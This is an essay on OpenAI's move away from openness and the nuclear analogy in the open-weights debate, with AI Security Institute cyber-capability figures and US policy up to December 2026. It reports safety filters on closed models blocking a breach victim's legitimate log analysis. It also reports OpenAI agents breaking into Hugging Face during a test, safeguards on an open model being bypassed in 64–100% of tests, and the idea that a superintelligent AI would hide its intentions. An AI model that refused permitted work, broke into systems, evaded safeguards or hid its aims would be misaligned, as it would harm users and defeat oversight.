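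By then OpenAI also needed money. In June 2017 Sutskever had told Musk that "95% of progress" came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and that the smallest competitive computer cluster was now ten to a hundred times larger than before. A month later he wanted OpenAI to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. GPT-3, released in 2020, needed over 17,000 times the computing power of the first GPT. OpenAI kept the model's weights private and sold access through an online service. It said that sales would pay for research, that few outsiders could run so large a model anyway, and that it could cut off people who misused the service.

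The GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. That week, Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had simply been wrong to share its work so openly, and that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

In a talk at Stanford, excerpted in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), an interviewer asked Sutskever whether safety or money had driven OpenAI's decision to close. Sutskever replied that the models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the driver. He said OpenAI was "in the competitive phase", and that safety would one day be the obvious reason. His example of a model too powerful to release was one that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, from the paperwork to hiring the technicians.

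Rivalry could also push OpenAI toward openness. In October 2022 Altman told the board that he wanted to release a model that people could run at home, about as capable as GPT-3, before Stability AI (known for its open models) or someone else did. He reasoned in the email, which Willison (2026) quotes, that this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Sutskever worried in texts that year that OpenAI was not going far enough with open source "to really hurt stability". Heath recounts in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* that Mira Murati, then a senior executive, saw a chance to set standards and keep OpenAI's lead but did not want to rush out a release only because Stability had one coming.

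OpenAI released no new open-weights language model until August 2025, when it released two, called gpt-oss. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had released strong open models, and Altman had said that OpenAI was on the wrong side of history on open source. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell short of the level defined as high in OpenAI's safety rules. Alexander had hoped in 2015 for roughly this process of deciding what to share. In July 2026 OpenAI signed an open letter in favour of open weights, along with Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and more than a hundred others, but it still keeps its strongest models closed.

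### Was the post prophetic?

The evidence is very uneven for the three claims these events suggest, which are that Alexander warned OpenAI's founders, that he convinced them, and that the company became less open as a result.

There is good evidence that the founders accepted the argument early. Sutskever restated it accurately within the hour and drew a policy from it, Musk agreed, and Brockman was ready to tell Wired much the same in March. But they accepted a weak form of it, in which OpenAI would become closed later. Altman's planned board veto shows that they had partly accepted this before Alexander's post. The post gave them a clearer reason for an exception to openness that they already intended to make.

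The evidence that the post caused OpenAI's later secrecy is weak. The Charter echoes Sutskever's email, and he was still chief scientist when OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, so the post's argument may have made secrecy easier to justify. But the reasons OpenAI gave when it withheld its work were misuse in 2019, largely money in 2020 and mostly competition in 2023. None of these is the post's concern that a careless person running open AI code could start a hard takeoff. Google, which had never promised to be open, also withheld the size of its main language model in the spring of 2023. OpenAI would probably have become secretive even if Alexander had never written the post.

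It is harder to say whether events proved him right, partly because readers took different things from his post. The 2017 essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* cites it, together with Bostrom's paper, on the harm of sharing very destructive technology, but the essay is mainly about competition. It argues that DeepMind once had a comfortable lead and could have stopped to check its work. When OpenAI became a credible rival, each laboratory had a reason to hurry, and published results made it easier for others to join in. On this view, OpenAI would have been dangerous even if it had kept its research secret.

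The essay's author thought it more likely that neither laboratory was working on anything close to superintelligence. In that case, sharing the research was a public good, and the harm was that OpenAI drew money and attention away from work on controlling AI. The essay's example was the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that had just made its largest grant to date to get a seat on OpenAI's board.

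The race did come, and OpenAI's founders say the company helped to drive it. Openness seems to have contributed less than the essay's other concern, the existence of a strong competitor. The race became most intense after OpenAI had stopped publishing its methods, when ChatGPT showed how much money there was to make. The disaster Alexander feared, in which someone downloads the plans for a superintelligence and switches it on, has not happened. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July 2026, but that failure came from inside a company that had stopped sharing its best work.

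Alexander was warning about the last stage before superintelligence, and no laboratory has given away a system of that kind. The harmless release of GPT-2 is very little evidence about that stage, so it does not refute him.

### Alexander's revision

Alexander no longer makes the argument in its old form. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, he calls himself neutral. He doubts that open weights can last, but he is happy to let that become clear by itself.

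In a closing note, he explains how his view of the technology has changed. He admits that early critics, himself included, overlooked computing power and scaling, and says they "assumed AI would take the form of algorithms that could simply leak". On that assumption, anyone with a leaked algorithm could have become a leading laboratory. He writes that people with an open model now "can use it but not improve upon it", which frightens him less.

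The assumption was reasonable at the time, and OpenAI's research director, Sutskever, largely shared it. In February 2016 he wrote that AI was out of reach because "we lack key ideas", and that big computer clusters helped but mattered less. Sixteen months later he told Musk the opposite.

This weakens the premise that whoever downloads a published design can run it at full power. Someone who downloads the weights gets today's model but lacks the machines to train a stronger one. This doesn't weaken the other premises, though the race is now between a few very rich companies, whether or not anyone publishes.

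"Not improve upon it" is a little too strong, because Alexander says in the same essay that anybody can download a model trained not to hack and retrain it to hack. A large company or a government could do much more, and Sutskever had them in mind when he wrote of overwhelming hardware.

Alexander still thinks open models are dangerous, because nobody can permanently safeguard them against misuse or against turning on humans. He worries less about an open model taking over. Nobody yet knows how to align AI, so the big companies have not created a safe situation that hobbyists could ruin. If the companies solved alignment, their lead of roughly six months would give them time to warn everyone and prepare. He also sees merit in the case for open weights, which are the only way for an AI to truly belong to its user and could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

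His reason for not campaigning is political. People much prefer reacting to a disaster to preparing for one, so early action takes a lot of political effort and is worthwhile only where the first warning would come too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. With hacking, by contrast, he expects criminals to do some billions of dollars of damage using open models, after which the government will panic and ban them, unless defenders with their own AIs turn out to cope.

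Alexander applies the same reasoning, less comfortably, to biological attacks. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an anthrax campaign that would have killed one person will kill two, and a ban will follow. The best objection, which he raises himself, is that attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that nobody may try one between those two points. He replies that AI should make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that the hacking alone should alarm people enough.

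Alexander thinks that fighting open weights now would use up all the political capital of people who worry about AI, and that they would lose anyway. He would still support good policies that happen to harm open weights, as long as their supporters admit the harm. He adds, "If this ends up destroying the world, sorry, I meant well."

Waiting is risky because nobody can recall published weights. A ban after the first disaster would stop new releases but leave existing copies in circulation. That is tolerable if those models are only slightly dangerous, which requires AI capabilities to grow slowly enough for a small disaster to come before a large one. Alexander thought openness was reckless in 2015 because he expected no such warning, whereas his willingness to wait in 2026 depends on getting one.

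## The nuclear comparison in the debate over open weights

The phrase "giving everyone nukes" is a paraphrase that does not appear in Alexander's essay. The closest line is a jab at Musk, who had said that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex that Musk was right, "so AI probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should".

Just before that line, Alexander described the history of the bomb more optimistically than the slogan suggests. For a few years only the United States had nuclear weapons, and after Hiroshima and Nagasaki it mostly did not press its advantage. Then the Russians stole the plans, and by 2015 countries from Israel to North Korea had the bomb and things were, in his words, "pretty okay". He could accept several governments having nuclear weapons, but he thought it mad to put the plans for an unstable bomb in every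 library to prevent a brief monopoly.

Another blogger, who invested in AI start-ups, made the comparison independently on 26 December 2015. The blogger asked whether anyone would hand out nuclear technology on the theory that good people with bombs would outnumber bad people with bombs.

### Accident, malice and release

People have used the comparison to make three claims. Alexander uses it to warn about accidents, in which somebody builds the device with good intentions and it destroys everyone, as in his parable of the Model T bomb. Later writers mostly use it to warn about malice, where the device works as intended and its owner wants to hurt people. Others use it to argue that release is permanent, because nobody can get the plans back.

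Accidents and malice need different remedies. Proof that a design is unstable might stop most careless builders, since they don't want to die, but it would not stop a terrorist. The only protection against terrorists is to keep the device out of their reach. Permanence does no harm by itself (nobody wants to recall penicillin, for example), but it makes a mistake about accidents or malice much more harmful.

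Bostrom worked out the malicious version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in a thought experiment he called "easy nukes". A nuclear bomb is hard to make because it needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes a large industrial effort to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to make one, such as sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Among billions of people, a few will always want to cause mass destruction. Bostrom thinks that if each of them could destroy a city from a kitchen, civilisation would be devastated unless states could watch people closely enough to stop them in time.

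In Bostrom's story, the bomb is easy to build, and no laboratory could have hidden this for long. With AI, a developer chooses whether to publish the weights. But rivals may steal a model or build their own, so keeping weights secret may only delay their access. The length of that delay and what defenders do during it then matter a great deal.

### Radio Shack and the Manhattan Project

Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research helped make modern AI possible, has used the comparison repeatedly. In November 2023 he was arguing online with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had asked whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the AI that takes over in the *Terminator* films. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," Hinton wrote, adding that the good guys would always have bigger ones. Benzinga's *Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too* quotes LeCun's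 reply: "AI is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities."

LeCun's answer isn't quite enough, because people can use a technology for things its designers never intended. Hinton's joke also falls short, because it mocks the argument for many AIs, in which a well-meaning majority keeps the villains in check, by replacing AI with a weapon that can't defend anyone. A second bomb can't shield a city from the first; it can only be used to threaten retaliation. But an AI can find and fix a flaw that another AI would have used to break in, so the comparison holds only if that kind of defence fails.

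Hinton gave a more practical reason at a conference in Toronto in February 2024. He said that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack" (an electronics chain), because bad actors could then fine-tune (retrain) them. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reports that he no longer thought slowing AI down was feasible and wanted regulators to concentrate on closing off large models. He has also likened a large model's weights to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb. This is a better comparison than the shop because weights, like fissile material, are the part that takes the most money and industry to produce.

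A few weeks later, two technology investors joined the dispute. Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, asked Marc Andreessen, who champions open-source AI, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" The malicious owner Khosla had in mind was a rival government, China. He believed America was in an economic war with China that it had to win, as Confino (2024) recounts in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*.

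Andreessen answered by taking the comparison literally. He wrote that if AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, OpenAI should have security clearances, constant internal surveillance and armed guards. He said it instead had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and he assumed that China was downloading the American laboratories' research every night. He called the idea absurd because "AI isn't nukes, it's math".

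The remark about maths is weak, because a bomb design is only physics and governments still keep it secret. The remark about guards is much stronger, because stolen weights are as useful to a thief as published ones. Anyone who believes that a model is like a bomb should want its developer to guard it like one, and Khosla agreed that the leading laboratories needed stronger security. LeCun joined in, complaining that nobody was trying to ban closed AI, while some people were invoking national security or "the fantasy of existential risk" to lobby for restrictions on open AI. None of them was neutral. Khosla's firm had put $50 million into OpenAI, and LeCun's employer released open models.

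Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related comparison when he likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In May 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told students at Stanford that this was "stupid", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. Huang said that a billion people have Nvidia's processors and that he recommends them to his family, but "I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody".

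Only part of this applies to weights. They also have many harmless uses, so Huang's point about ordinary owners still holds. But customs officers can stop a chip at a border, whereas anyone can copy weights for almost nothing. A reader who commented under the article made a better comparison, calling a single processor "0.001% of an atomic bomb factory", which would make finished weights the factory's product.

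### Where the likeness holds

The comparison is weakest on civilian value. Households have no use for a warhead, so the public loses nothing from a ban on private ones, but open models do ordinary work. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, found that American companies already use Chinese open models widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. Nuclear technology as a whole, which includes power stations and cancer treatment, is a fairer parallel than the bomb.

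The nuclear comparison works better for scarce inputs. States limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling fissile material, and the nearest equivalent in AI is compute. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei argued that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. The US government is acting on similar reasoning. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a November rule that restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

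Limits on computing power are easier to get around than limits on uranium, though. A developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, which takes far less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei thinks this can bring Chinese laboratories to within a few months of American ones, though not past them. A shortage of chips also hinders training much more than use, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can use it without training it themselves. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, therefore argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

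Does holding the product let someone make a better one? Alexander now thinks not, but making a model more dangerous is cheap. The House committee puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from the newest model of Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, at a few thousand dollars of compute. Building a stronger model still takes a lot of chips. (A bomb is no help in designing the next bomb, however, while a model can write code and suggest experiments, so this barrier may weaken.)

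Open weights are harder to recall than nuclear warheads. Inspectors can count missiles and watch engineers take them apart. The House committee's comparison is with the Chinese company Huawei, whose equipment spread through American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. That equipment at least stood on towers where people could find it, whereas a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products without telling anyone where it came from.

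A published model that is good at hacking becomes less useful to criminals as defenders repair the flaws it can find. How reassuring this is depends on whether defenders repair those flaws before criminals exploit them.

### Attackers and defenders

In July 2026, the industry was divided over whether wide access helps attackers or defenders. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter that OpenAI joined, began with 25 signatories, including Hugging Face. A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has a longer list that also includes Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

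The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, which outsiders may not be able to see. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This has the same problem as Alexander's plan to wait for a first disaster, since the signatories themselves admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them.

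Amodei agreed with much of the letter and opposed a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and pointed out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals. But he thought access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He wants safety testing to be mandatory before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with weaker models exempt.

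Testing is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it is less useful for predicting how quickly thousands of companies will repair their systems, which is the other half of the problem. Amodei's position also suits his company, which sells closed models, just as Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* makes this point about both camps, although OpenAI and Google signed the letter while selling mostly closed models.

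The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated how much time defenders have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest needed an expert with ten years of it. The paper then compared each open model's release date with those of closed models that had done about as well. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro lagged by five months.

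The testers also had the models attack simulated corporate networks. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. That result sets the upper end of AISI's estimate that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a closed model from February.

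These figures are rough. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI gives their results less weight because it tested on only a few networks. Its testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. They also could not tell whether open models would match the sudden jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April.

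Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In September, five months after Anthropic announced this limited release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for the company in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's next open model, GLM-5.3, could also build complete attacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in between 64% and 100% of their tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open model it had tested. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once but still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

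Criminals already use models weaker than the strongest ones. In late September and early October, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House committee, relying on public reports, writes that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Hinton warned about this kind of misuse, though the attack was far smaller in scale than a nuclear one.

The best example on the other side is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that a Chinese open model helped after closed ones refused. Staff first asked leading closed models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese model, on their own machines and did in hours what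 usually takes days, without sending any stolen credentials to an outside company. The model helped them understand the attack, but Hugging Face does not claim that it drove the attackers out.

When it published this account, Hugging Face did not yet know that the attacking agents were OpenAI's. The episode supports the "many AIs" argument of 2015, but awkwardly, because the rogue agents came from the laboratory that had promised to protect the world through openness. Hugging Face got help from GLM-5.2, an independent AI that OpenAI could not switch off. But GLM-5.2 only had to read a log, which is much easier than defeating a rogue AI, and people did the repairs. Closed developers could also provide some of the same help by checking who the defenders are and relaxing the filters for them. Hugging Face says the experience is no argument against safeguards on closed models.

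The nuclear comparison fits much better in biology. Engineers can repair software, but *Some thoughts on open-source AI* describes human bodies as "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface", even though the post starts from a strong presumption in favour of openness. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic weapon. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme during the Covid pandemic.

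Some dangerous biological information is already public, including the smallpox genome, which the US National Institutes of Health makes available. But turning a sequence into a weapon takes laboratory skill that few people have. An open model that supplied that skill would come close to Bostrom's easy nuke, and nobody could withdraw it. Amodei was describing what sufficiently capable models might do rather than a model already in circulation, and AISI's estimate covers only hacking.

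### American policy in December 2026

The US government restricts chip sales but so far has not restricted open weights. In the summer, senior officials discussed sanctions on Chinese makers of open models, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the officials backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July they adopted a position of supporting open weights while accusing the Chinese company Moonshot of copying Anthropic's work through distillation.

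In June, President Trump signed an order for a system of testing AI models before release. When officials showed companies the details on 4 August, the system was voluntary and excluded open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, says that the system covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that it might later cover open models if they made a breakthrough. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, also reported that officials were considering adding open models. The exemption is hard to reconcile with the fact that releasing a model's weights cannot be undone. By mid-October the government had not published the framework, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, so outsiders could not be sure which models it covered.

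In November the administration was considering a milder measure than a ban, which would require American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to a Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Reuters did not know whether the idea was gaining support. Two days later the House committees published their recommendations. The first was to build an American alternative to the Chinese models, and later ones were to track which models companies run and punish illicit distillation. At the beginning of December 2026, American companies could still publish open weights, and run Chinese ones, without a mandatory federal safety test.
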